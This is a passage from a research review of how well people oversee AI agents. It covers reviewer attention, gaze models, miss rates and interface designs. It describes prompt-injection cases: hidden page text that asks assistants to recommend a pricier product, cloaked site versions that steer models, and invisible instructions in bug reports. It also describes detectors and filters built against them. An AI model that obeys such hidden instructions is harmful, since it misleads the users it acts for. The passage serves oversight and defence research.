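Dissanayake and colleagues heard similar accounts when they interviewed 12 regular AI users, eight of them students, before their programming experiment. One checked a few functions and never read the rest of the code. Another watched YouTube while the agent worked. Several said they checked less when they were in a hurry or after an agent had done well a few times. Some did this deliberately, while others realised they were doing it only after something went wrong. One participant became more careful after an AI tool cited an article that did not exist.

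In both sets of interviews, people described their own habits, and nobody observed them at work. The two accounts agree that people mostly judge an agent by what it delivers. Only one of the 17 developers' examples comes close to checking the agent's input. That developer made sure the agent had not missed important files in its analysis.

### Has anyone tested the review of inputs?

These studies mainly tested whether people can review actions and results. The table shows how much of the agent's input they could see.

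| Study | What people reviewed | What they could see of the agent's input |
|---|---|---|
| *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* | Actions, in a recording | The part of each page on Operator's screen |
| Li, Dai and colleagues | Mostly results | Files such as CVs, but not notes hidden in them |
| scalex.dev's game | Proposed commands | Extracts in the agent's log |
| Anthropic's tester study | Proposed commands | Not part of what the study measured |
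| Dhanorkar and colleagues | Plans, finished code and test results | Often available, but people rarely described checking it |

None of these studies gave people an agent's complete input and asked them to find the problem before the agent acted. We therefore can't infer from the low detection rates how well people would do if they had that input and knew that checking it was their job.

There also appears to be no study that has recorded a reviewer's gaze and an agent's input on the same page and linked both to what the reviewer missed. Dissanayake and colleagues came closest by recording the gaze of people overseeing a coding agent, but they averaged the data over whole tasks and did not match it to particular lines of code or to the agent's input.

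*GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, November 2026) describes software that could help with such a study. The software uses a webcam to estimate which lines of code a developer looks at and for how long. It saves the text that was on the screen and the exact context it prepared for an AI assistant, and marks visible text that the developer apparently did not look at.

No study has yet tested GAZEAIDE with participants, and its developers have not measured how accurately it identifies single lines during normal reading. It also builds the assistant's context largely from what the person has viewed, which makes the two readers' material more alike, whereas a web-browsing agent collects pages its user may never open. A study of oversight would have to log everything such an agent received, track the reviewer's eyes on the rendered page, and plant a problem at a known place. In the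 approval game, for example, such a study would show whether the players who allowed "npm run analyze" overlooked the script or read it and thought it harmless.

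## Can we predict from a page what a reviewer will miss?

Before anyone uses a review screen, its designer would like to know which sentences people will miss. Existing models predict eye movements along a line of text, across a screen and over program code. At best, these models predict the second stage of a catch, in which the reviewer looks at the revealing content. The best evidence on whether people also recognise what they look at comes from experiments on proofreading, medical scans and searches for rare objects.

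### Predicting fixations word by word

E-Z Reader, the classic model of eye movements in reading, uses each word's length, how common it is and how predictable it is in context. From these, it predicts a sequence of fixations, including where the eyes land in each word and how long they stay there.

E-Z Reader simulates a reader who handles one word at a time. The reader first checks whether the word is familiar, which takes less time for common and predictable words. Once the word passes this check, the reader starts planning an eye movement to the next word, then finishes identifying the current word and shifts attention to the next one before the eyes move. If the next word is easy enough to pass its own check before the planned movement is final, the reader cancels that movement and aims for the word after it. The simulated reader therefore mostly skips words it has already recognised.

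*Eyettention II* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) replaces these rules with a neural network trained on eye-tracking records. The network takes as input a sentence, the length of each word and all the fixations so far. It calculates the probability that the eyes will go to each word next, using mainly the words close to the current fixation. It then picks one word at random according to these probabilities and estimates where the eyes will land and how long they will stay. Finally, it adds the new fixation to its input and repeats.

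In the strictest English test, neither the readers nor the sentences were in the training data. The researchers scored the similarity between two people's or models' eye movements from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. The table also includes SWIFT, an older model in which readers process several words at once.

| Compared with a real reader | Position of fixations | Duration of fixations |
|---|---|---|
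| Eyettention II | 0.879 | 0.762 |
| Another person reading the same sentence | 0.855 | 0.686 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.840 | 0.612 |
| SWIFT | 0.758 | 0.554 |

Eyettention II's predictions were closer to the readers' eye movements than those were to one another. This is possible because people read quite differently and the network produces something like an average. It is less impressive at predicting single fixations. Its estimates of their duration were off by about 65 milliseconds on average, compared with 68 for guessing the average duration every time.

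The network is also less accurate in new conditions. When Deng and colleagues trained it on one laboratory's recordings and tested it on another's, the average error in duration was 75 milliseconds, compared with 36 for a version trained on the second laboratory's recordings. Some further training on those recordings brought the error down to 36. A company using such a model would probably have to record some of its own reviewers first. It would also be using the model on whole pages, whereas the English sentences in these tests averaged 11 to 20 words and had no menus or buttons around them.

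### Predicting gaze on a screen

A saliency model takes a picture of a screen and produces a saliency map. In *UEyes*, Jiang, Leiva and colleagues (2023) tested several of these models on eye-tracking records from 62 people across 1,980 screens. Song and colleagues later used the same records with general-purpose AI models.

The most common measure of a saliency map is its AUC, the chance that the map gives a higher value to a point people looked at than to one they didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect map scores 1. UMSI, an existing model trained on people's cursor movements over various designs, scored 0.778. After further training on 1,872 of the UEyes screens, it scored 0.878 on the other 108. An improved version scored 0.905.

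Training on interfaces made a bigger difference to the correlation between the predicted and actual maps, which rose from 0.43 to 0.70, and the improved version reached 0.83. GPT-5.4, the best general-purpose model in the later study, scored 0.41 without such training, though it was tested on the full set of screens. Training on only one kind of screen helped less. A version trained only on web pages had an AUC of 0.813 on desktop programs, compared with 0.890 for the version trained on every kind of screen in the dataset.

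Most of the models' errors were false positives. The models tended to mark all the text and images as likely to attract attention, although people looked at only some of them. The AUC hardly penalises this kind of error, so a designer who trusts the map from a high-scoring model may expect reviewers to see a warning that they will miss.

People looked most often at the upper left of the screen, and more at text than at pictures. But they saw each screen for only seven seconds and had no particular task. A reviewer checking a delivery date may look elsewhere.

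### Predicting gaze on program code

Programmers who read code to find faults do work more like a reviewer's. *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, from July 2026, tests a model that estimates what share of their viewing time programmers spend on each word. The table shows how well the model's estimates correlate with actual viewing times in three eye-tracking studies, and how well one programmer's times correlate with the others'.

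| Task | Model and programmers | One programmer and the others |
|---|---|---|
| Describing Java code within whole projects (10 people) | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Describing single Java functions (10 people) | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Finding bugs in C programs (21 people) | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The model's predictions correlate with a programmer's viewing times about as well as another programmer's times do. Both correlations are lowest when programmers are looking for bugs, the task most like review. This may be because people differ more in how they search for bugs than in how they read a program to describe it. But the bug study also used a different programming language, shorter functions and less meaningful names, so the task may not be the reason.

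These results don't show which words programmers will never look at, because the model is given the words they did look at and predicts only how they divide their time among them. In a further test, a version of the model predicted the next five words programmers would look at. Only 22% of the words it listed were correct, though the small versions of GPT-5 and Claude did worse.

### Why people miss what they look at

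Readers often recognise the words they skip, so even if we could predict perfectly which words they skip, we would not know what they miss.

Reviewers can also look at a word and miss what is wrong with it. *Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement* describes experiments in which readers often failed to notice that a short word such as "of" or "to" was missing or repeated. One explanation is that readers correct the text without realising it, because they can tell what the writer meant. This makes ordinary reading easier but could be a problem in review. A reviewer who expects a hotel to offer refunds might read "refunds are now available" where the page has "refunds are not available".

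E-Z Reader was not designed to predict such oversights. According to *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, the model covers reactions to severe breaches of grammar but not to misspellings or other grammar errors. The paper also found that readers notice some kinds of everyday error more than others. A model of what reviewers miss would have to account for these differences as well as where people look.

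*Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) offers a general explanation of why people miss things in plain view. During a single fixation, a person doesn't have time to identify everything they can see clearly enough to identify. In one example, 17 letters are close enough to the point of fixation to identify, but the person has time for 12 at most. If identifying an item takes too long, people drop it and move on to the next. They need more evidence to recognise an unlikely item, so they are more likely to drop it too early. Afterwards, they feel that they have seen everything because they have a general impression of the whole scene. Even when people search for a T among Ls, they typically miss a clearly visible T 5% to 10% of the time.

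*Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts the best-known medical example, in which 24 experienced radiologists searched five CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking confirmed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. Even if the four who noticed the gorilla also looked straight at it, only a quarter of those who looked recognised it.

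This failure is called inattentional blindness, in which people miss something unexpected because they are concentrating on another task. The radiologists were looking for small white spots, and the gorilla was large and dark. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that the radiologists' expertise may have guided them away from it. A reviewer comparing prices might likewise look at a sentence about an automatic renewal without taking it in. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes that radiologists can also become less likely to notice other abnormalities once they have noticed one.

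In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) tested how doctors read text, which is closer to reviewing a web page than examining a scan with a gorilla in it. They gave 90 doctors four written radiology reports, with three minutes to read each one and describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that did not belong. For 44 of the doctors it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and for the other 46 it was a sentence about normal pupils in the middle of a passage about the spine.

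Of the doctors who received the television quote, 75% reported it, but only 22% of the others reported the medical sentence. Some doctors may have noticed the inserted text without mentioning it, so the true rates could be higher. Senior doctors reported it more often than those in training (61% compared with 43%), but this difference could be due to chance. Members of the research team who knew there was something to find had spotted the inserted text easily.

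After noticing a problem, a reviewer still has to act on it. Of the 43 doctors who noticed the inserted text, only one mentioned that they would contact the radiology department about it. Another wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin and drew a smiley face.

This suggests that reviewers will miss a plausible sentence in the wrong place much more often than an absurd one. A reviewer who reads a product page will probably be surprised by an instruction for an AI agent to talk like a pirate, but not by a false statement that only the more expensive model works with the customer's machine.

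### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this prevalence effect in 2005 with simulated baggage screening. Participants missed about 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, which cites this result, reports that trained radiologists and security officers also show the effect.

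Later studies have found even higher miss rates. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of cases or fewer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

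Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets more often. In some experiments, people got so used to pressing the "no target" key that they pressed it too soon, and they could catch these mistakes when allowed to correct their last answer. But this can't explain every case, because people searching for two kinds of target at once also miss the rarer kind more often.

Boredom may explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed a larger share of the targets when they were rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of that difference.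 The researchers relied on participants' own reports and did not control when their minds wandered, so the result doesn't prove that mind wandering causes the misses.

Rarity seems to affect both whether people look at a target and whether they recognize it. In earlier eye-tracking studies that Dewis and colleagues describe, people often missed rare targets because they never looked at them. When they did look at one, they were more likely to mistake it for something harmless than they were with a common target.

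This matters because reviewers seldom see a bad input. Khodayari and colleagues found text addressed to AI systems on about eight in every million web pages. Outdated or misleading pages are surely much more common, but most of what an agent reads for an ordinary task is probably fine. The prevalence effect may also partly explain why the paid testers in Anthropic's study did so much worse than the players of the approval game.

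Reviewers also have a vaguer target than most people in these experiments. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for both specific objects and anything in certain broad categories. When the category targets were rarer than the specific objects, people missed 37.5% of the category targets but only 5% of the specific objects. Reviewers look for anything that should change the agent's decision, which is a very broad category whose members are rare. Review procedures can try to counter both problems, for instance by giving reviewers something more specific to look for.

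### A worked example

Suppose an agent is about to book a hotel room for someone who asked for free cancellation. The page's fourth paragraph states that the room is non-refundable. The table applies the formula for a catch to several versions of this situation. All the probabilities are invented.

| Situation | Displayed | Looked at | Recognised | Acted on | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
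| The sentence is in the fourth paragraph | 1 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 13.5% |
| The sentence is next to the approval button | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 48.6% |
| It is in the fourth paragraph, but the reviewer has had training in booking terms | 1 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20.3% |
| It is in the fourth paragraph, and such problems are very rare | 1 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 5.4% |
| The sentence is in the page's data but the browser does not display it | 0 | – | – | – | 0% |

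In the first row, the calculation is 1 × 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.135. Moving the sentence helps much more than the training because looking is the weakest stage. Even then, the reviewer misses the problem more than half the time.

A gaze model could help estimate only the "Looked at" column. A designer who used its prediction as the chance that a reviewer will catch a problem would assume that reviewers recognise every problem they look at and always act on it.

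### Which predictions can a designer rely on?

Several predictions about ordinary readers and searchers are well supported. People look more at the top and left of a page than at the lower right. They are more likely to look directly at long words than short ones, and they spend less time on familiar words. When searching, they miss more targets if the targets are rare. The evidence that people overlook a sentence because it sounds plausible is weaker because it comes mainly from one experiment with doctors.

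These are averages, so they can help a designer choose between two places for a warning but can't predict what a particular reviewer will miss on a particular page. Chance also affects what people miss. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* showed people the same displays twice. In one condition, they missed a target both times on 17.8% of the displays, more often than expected by chance. In another, they did so on only 4.8%, about as often as expected by chance. Some targets are therefore consistently hard to find, and a model might learn to recognise them, but nobody can predict the misses due to chance.

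No study appears to have tested whether a gaze model trained on ordinary reading predicts which problems an agent's reviewers miss. The low correlations for finding bugs are a reason to doubt that it would.

To test this, researchers could take ordinary hotel and shop pages and add a visible sentence to some of them that ought to stop the agent. They would vary the sentence's position, the length and familiarity of its words, and how out of place it seems. Before anyone read the pages, the researchers would record each model's prediction of how likely people are to miss each sentence. One group would then read the pages for their own purposes, while another reviewed them for an agent that was about to act. The added sentence would appear on half the pages for some reviewers and on one page in fifty for others.

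The experimenters would use an eye tracker to check whether reviewers looked at the sentence, and would record whether they stopped the agent. They would ask reviewers what they had understood only at the end of the session, because asking earlier would tell them what to look for. The experiment would be expensive because it would need many reviewers. With a problem on one page in fifty, a reviewer who reads 100 pages sees only two, so it would take 100 reviewers and 10,000 page readings to get 200 chances to miss something.

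The researchers should also compare the gaze models with a simple rule that ranks sentences by their position on the page. If the rule predicts what reviewers miss at least as well as the models do, designers could just use the rule.

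## Can a reviewer's eyes or behaviour show that something was missed?

Gaze models predict, before anyone opens a page, what people will miss on it. While a reviewer works, software can record where they look, how long they take and what they type. An organisation could use these records to warn a reviewer, before they approve something, that they may have missed a problem, or to find out afterwards why a check failed. Researchers have studied radiologists in this way since the 1970s.

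### Three kinds of miss

In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded clinicians' eye movements during a search of chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer. As Wu and Wolfe recount in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (2019), the researchers sorted the misses into three groups:

- search errors, in which the clinician never looked at the nodule
- recognition errors, in which the clinician looked at it briefly and moved on
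- decision errors, in which the clinician looked at it for some time but did not report it, presumably having dismissed it as harmless

*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how researchers sorted missed nodules by where clinicians looked and for how long. A miss counted as a search error if the clinician's gaze never landed within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, which is about 3 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. If the gaze did land that close, the researchers used dwell time, the time the eyes spend on or near a spot, to classify the miss. They counted it as a recognition error if the dwell time was less than 600 milliseconds and as a decision error if it was longer. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors.

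In the formula for a catch, a search error is a failure to look (L) and a recognition error is a failure to recognise (R). A decision error can be a failure to recognise (R) or to act (A). For example, a reviewer who looks at "non-refundable" for two seconds and still approves the booking may have misunderstood the term, or understood it and thought it didn't matter.

The 600-millisecond rule is crude. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* argues that people need longer to recognise some abnormalities than others, so a single cut-off may put misses in the wrong group. The cut-off would also need changing for text, because readers make only two or three fixations in 600 milliseconds.

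The proportions also vary with the type of scan and how radiologists go through it. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors were relatively rare in one study of chest CT scans, which show the body as a stack of thin slices. In a virtual tour of the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. According to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, search errors were more common among radiologists who looked widely across each slice (60%) than among those who kept their eyes on one area and moved quickly through the stack (30%). The 1978 proportions are therefore a poor guide to how people miss things on web pages.

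People usually have to look near something to find it. In a CT study reported by Diagnostic Imaging, 990 of the 992 nodules that radiologists correctly identified were close to a point they had looked at. But the radiologists identified only 47% to 83% of the nodules their gaze had covered, depending on the radiologist.

The radiologists in that study searched only 27% of the lung tissue on average, which is not necessarily a fault. Wu and Wolfe point out that experts learn where they don't need to look, just as someone looking for a pepper grinder doesn't check the kitchen floor. A reviewer can usually ignore a page's menu and footer, so software that warned them about every unread part would mostly waste their time.

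A reviewer's own account of where they looked cannot replace eye tracking. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a picture for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would look.

To sort misses into the three groups, researchers have to know where the nodule was. During a real review, nobody knows which sentence contains the problem, so software can only point out parts the reviewer has not looked at, or parts they looked at for a long time without comment. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* cites a 16% improvement when people read an X-ray a second time with feedback based on how long they had looked at each area. But Wu and Wolfe note that showing people where they had looked did not help in other search tasks.

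### Can eye movements show whether someone has understood a text?

In *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements*, Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024) tried to predict whether a particular person would correctly answer a particular question about a paragraph. They used eye-tracking records from 360 native English speakers reading newspaper articles. The paragraphs averaged 109 words, and after each one participants answered a multiple-choice question without being able to look back. Half of the participants had seen the question before reading.

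Those who had not seen the question answered correctly 81% of the time, so a model that always predicted a correct answer would be right equally often. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of correct answers that the model identifies and the percentage of wrong answers that it identifies. A model that always predicts a correct answer scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

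They also trained a model on the paragraph and the question, without eye movements. This model can learn that some questions are harder than others, so eye tracking is only worthwhile if it improves on that model's predictions. The table shows the balanced accuracy for people who had not seen the question.

| What was new to the model | Text only | Best model with eye movements |
|---|---|---|
| The reader | 63.1% | 64.1% |
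| The text | 54.8% | 55.5% |
| Both | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| All three tests combined | 58.7% | 59.2% |

Eye movements added half a percentage point overall. Even this slightly overstates their contribution, because the best model differs from row to row. Two models that used only eye movements scored 51% and 52%.

The text-only model does best with new readers because it has learned from other people's answers to the same questions. It would rarely have this advantage in oversight, since agents open many pages that the software has no answers for. The row for new texts is closer to oversight by a regular reviewer whose earlier reading the software has recorded.

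A later benchmark, *EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025), lets researchers compare such models on several datasets. It uses AUC, which here is the chance that a model gives a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one. On the newspaper articles, the text-only model had an AUC of 0.611 and the best model with eye movements had 0.629. On another dataset, listed as *SBSAT RC*, the text-only model scored 0.671 with new readers but 0.437 with new texts, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best model with eye movements scored 0.559 on the new texts. Reading speed alone was little or no better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.52 on three datasets.

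*LEXIC* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) describes a model small enough to run on a reader's own device. It uses eye movements and word length and frequency. Its AUC was 0.554 for new readers, 0.529 for new texts and 0.520 when both were new. It gives one estimate after the person has finished a passage, so it can't identify which sentence they misunderstood.

Shubi and colleagues leave open whether eye movements contain too little information about understanding or current models fail to extract it, so better models may do better. For now, people may trust feedback based on gaze more than these scores justify. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) found that participants rated an AI assistant's analysis of their reading as more accurate when it used their eye movements (5.50) than when it did not (4.31). These ratings don't show whether the analysis was right, and the difference disappeared on harder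 paragraphs.

### What distinguished people who caught an agent's mistakes?

The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is much closer to agent oversight. Each of the 36 participants did six tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, visibly failed the supplied tests in another, and in the third had a defect that the tests did not reveal. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a watch that recorded their heartbeat and breathing. Software logged their typing, cursor movements and messages to the agent.

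Participants missed most of the silent defects but were usually confident in their code. After seeing their first-round results, they went from 10 catches in 36 tasks to 18 in 35. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed (4.17, then 4.09), so it did not indicate whether they had found the defect.

The number of checks participants ran was not a much better guide to whether they had missed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. Participants did more than the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so a simple activity log would have made nearly all of them look careful. Their tests or questions produced evidence of the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they failed to recognise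 it.

Some other measures did differ between catches and misses:

| Measure | Defect fixed | Defect missed |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Participant's own rating of how thoroughly they had checked (out of 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |

Time on the task separated catches from misses most clearly, but participants who found a defect also had to repair it, so some of the extra time was a result of the catch. This makes time on the task less useful as an early warning. Participants also rated their own thoroughness at the end, so finding a defect may have raised their ratings. Their heartbeat and breathing did not differ reliably between catches and misses.

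Sixteen participants corrected one silent defect and missed the other, and they made about 7 more fixations per minute in the task where they succeeded. This runs against the apparent pattern in the fixation rates, that people who catch defects move their eyes less often.

Both results can be true because people differ in how often they move their eyes. Suppose there are two defects. Ana makes 140 fixations per minute and fixes both, while Ben makes 180 and misses both. Carla makes 167 when she fixes one and 160 when she misses the other. The average is then 149 for fixed defects and 173 for missed ones, even though Carla, the only person with both outcomes, had a higher rate when she succeeded. A warning based on the group averages would flag the defect Carla fixed and not the one she missed.

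After the researchers accounted for time and other differences between tasks, people still had better odds of a catch when their own fixation rate was higher, but the estimate was very uncertain. The odds ratio was 1.67, with a plausible range of 0.87 to 3.22, which includes 1, the value that would mean no relationship. The odds ratio for time on the task was 5.32, with a range of 2.50 to 11.35.

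What happened just before a task may also have affected whether participants fixed a silent defect. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. A visible failure may make people suspicious for a while, and one success may be enough to reassure them. However, the 11 cases came from only six people, and the order of the tasks also affected which defects they faced. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive. Overall, participants caught about 40% of silent defects both before and after a visible failure.

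These people were checking code that an agent had written, not pages it had read. Someone who is only reading may type nothing, so pauses in typing would reveal little.

### Where people look when an AI's advice is wrong

*Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied a task that involves more reading. Fifty-four people, most of them under 25, each read supporting evidence for 12 claims and judged whether the claims were true. They had correct AI advice for four claims, incorrect advice for four and no advice for the other four.

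| Advice | Confidence (out of 7) | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.22 | 78% |
| Correct | 5.93 | 77% |
| Incorrect | 5.79 | 82% |

Both correct and incorrect advice made people more confident. The small differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign here that incorrect advice misled people overall. Where they looked may help explain why. People looked at the claim and its evidence less with correct advice than with no advice. They looked at this text more when the advice was incorrect than when it was correct, possibly because something in the advice didn't fit.

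This is an average over many judgments, but a warning system has to work for individual ones. The researchers trained several models to predict from eye movements whether a person's judgment was correct. Most were right about 79% of the time, which the researchers considered fairly reliable. But people judged 77% to 82% of the claims correctly, so a model that always predicted a correct judgment would have done about as well. The eye-movement models had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Models that used only a questionnaire about the person, including their experience with AI, did slightly better, at 0.58 to 0.64.

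Sun and colleagues also found that the most useful eye movements depended on whether the advice was correct, and they suggest that models should account for this. In oversight, however, nobody knows in advance whether the agent is right.

Software could instead try to detect when a reviewer has doubts but hasn't acted on them. Selim, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?*, had 30 people judge image captions, half of which contained one wrong word. Models used eye movements to predict whether someone disagreed with a caption, with a balanced accuracy of 57% when trained on other people and 68% when trained on the same person. Adding video of their faces didn't help. The 57% and 68% scores may be optimistic, because they were 55% and 57% before the researchers searched for the most useful measurements and moments.

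### Are warnings worth the errors and the intrusion?

A model that does only slightly better than guessing can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 passages and misunderstands 19, the same rate as wrong answers in the newspaper study. A model that is right 55.5% of the time about both the understood and the misunderstood passages, matching the best score for new texts, would flag about 11 of the 19 and 36 of the other 81. Only 23% of its warnings would be right, compared with 19% if it flagged passages at random. If the reviewer misunderstood just 2 passages in 100, about 1 warning in 40 would be right. Reviewers would probably learn to dismiss these warnings, as many already do with permission prompts.

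Gaze and timing records can help show that a reviewer didn't read something, but they can't show that a reviewer who spent long enough on the right sentence understood it. A person who approves a 1,000-word page after ten seconds can't have read it all, since at 250 words a minute they had time for about 42 words. If their eyes never came near the cancellation terms, they almost certainly didn't read them.

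Gaze records also reveal things about reviewers that are unrelated to the page. In EyeBench, the best model for detecting dyslexia from eye movements had an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.629 for predicting an answer about a newspaper paragraph. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) describes how to estimate someone's score on a language test without giving them the test. Shubi and colleagues note that eye movements can identify individuals, and that systems for assessing comprehension could be unfair to older people, non-native speakers and people with eye conditions. They insist on explicit consent, but an employee may find it hard to refuse an employer. Selim and colleagues got their best results from models trained on individuals, which require the most recording of each person.

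The time a reviewer spends on a page reveals less about them than eye tracking does, and software can measure it without a camera. An employer could use it to flag approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the page, though reviewers might respond by leaving the page open longer. The evidence doesn't justify tracking reviewers' eyes all day to detect misses. Eye tracking makes more sense in tests with volunteers before a review screen goes into use, when designers can plant a problem in a known place.

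## Can an interface show reviewers what the agent read?

A review screen can help people without tracking their eyes. It can close the availability gap by showing the reviewer everything the agent received, or the agent's software can withhold from the agent whatever the page does not display. Designers can close the attention gap by marking important passages, warning about odd ones or fading the rest.

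The shop page with the kettle illustrates the first two approaches. Suppose the delivery time in the closed panel is three weeks, and the page contains a hidden request for AI assistants to recommend a more expensive kettle. The button that adds the kettle to the basket is only a picture, with a text label for screen readers.

| On the page | If the reviewer sees the agent's input | If the agent gets only displayed content |
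|---|---|---|
| Undisplayed sentence about the expensive kettle | The reviewer can read it, marked as undisplayed | The agent never receives it |
| Delivery time in the closed panel | The reviewer can read it, also marked | The agent receives it only if it opens the panel |
| Screen-reader label on the button | One more marked item, though harmless | The agent has to recognise the picture |
| Developers' comments in the code | Several more marked items | The agent never receives them |

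Withholding undisplayed text protects the user even when nobody is watching, but the agent may then buy a kettle that arrives too late.

### Showing the reviewer the agent's input

A side-by-side view would put the rendered page next to the text the model received and mark the differences. PARALLAX already separates visible from hidden text this way, but to measure websites rather than to help reviewers.

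The interface has to use a saved copy of what the model received, because the same address may show a different page in the reviewer's browser. Some sites offer agents a version in Markdown, a simple text format. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found three sites that used this version to steer the model. Two included instructions to trust the page over what the model learned in training, and one company told AI assistants how to describe the company and which categories not to put it in.

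PDFs pose a similar problem. According to *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026), programs that extract text from PDFs produce output that differs from the displayed page and from one program to another. Some recover text that the page never displays. Others change the order of visible words, which could attach a price to the wrong product. If the review screen uses a different program from the agent, the reviewer may check text that the agent never received.

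The agent's input also changes during a task. The test system described in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) limits the agent to 26,000 tokens. When a conversation gets too long, the system replaces the oldest steps with a short summary of facts. A reviewer approving a purchase late in the task would need to see this summary as well as the original pages, since an error in the summary would not appear on any page.

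The main drawback of a side-by-side view is clutter. Even the accessibility trees in the office tasks of Enomoto and colleagues averaged about 7,000 tokens per step. If that is roughly 5,000 words, a person would need about 20 minutes to read one step. The same researchers shortened the agent's history by giving GPT-5.1 only the changes from one step to the next, instead of the full pages from its last nine steps. Its average input fell from about 39,000 tokens to about 14,000, and it solved 58.8% of the tasks either way. A review screen could also show people only the changes, although this experiment had no human readers.

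Another way to reduce clutter is to mark only suspicious text. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a prototype that runs in the browser and checks the styling of each piece of text for signs that a person can't see it. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that searches PDFs and web pages for passages that resemble instructions to an AI system. The tool then takes a picture of the area where each passage should appear and runs character recognition on it. If words in the document's text are missing from the picture, they are probably hidden.

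PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 26 documents that Murray made to test it. On a collection of 3,402 documents, including papers, CVs and theses, its false-alarm rate was about 0.092%, or one document in 1,100. This is very low, but it might still be too high for the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found text addressed to AI systems on about eight pages per million. At PhantomLint's false-alarm rate, a million pages would produce about 920 false alarms, or about 115 for each page that contained such text. The tool makes more sense for CVs or papers, where hidden instructions are more common.

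By default, PhantomLint looks for text similar to ten phrases, such as a request for a positive review. It would probably not flag the extra problem in Howard's algebra quiz, which looked like any other problem. A full side-by-side view would include that problem, but the teacher would still have to notice it.

### Limiting the agent to what the page displays

GitHub, the site where programmers share code, uses both approaches for its coding agent. In a post on the security of its agents, GitHub says it shows users which files supply the agent's context and tries to remove invisible text before the agent receives it. Otherwise, an outsider could put invisible instructions in a bug report, and the person who assigned the report to the agent would not know about them. GitHub's *Application card* confirms that the agent filters hidden characters from comments and bug reports. Microsoft's *Security,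 risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* gives HTML comments as an example of what the filter removes, and describes it as reducing the risk rather than eliminating it.

Bug reports are mostly plain text, so removing the invisible parts does little harm. Web pages are harder because agents have good reasons to use some undisplayed text, such as the label on the basket button. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent working only from screenshots has to work out both what to do and where on the screen to do it. With an accessibility tree, the agent can name the button instead of locating it on the screen.

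*WebFovea* (2026) describes a compromise. Its agent must take its answers from the screenshot and may use the page's text only to verify them. One tool scrolls to a matching phrase, like Ctrl+F in a browser, but returns no text. A second tool returns up to 600 characters of text from the page's data. Only an instruction prevents the agent from taking an answer from that text, so text that isn't displayed could still influence it.

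The office tasks give a rough idea of how much worse agents do when they receive less of the page. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 67.0% of them with HTML but 52.4% with the accessibility tree. Adding a screenshot to the tree raised this to only 53.6%. HTML helped mostly with filtering lists, and Claude was no better at ordering items with it. These figures probably overstate the harm from removing undisplayed text, because the tree also leaves out layout details that a person can see. The researchers did not report results for screenshots alone.

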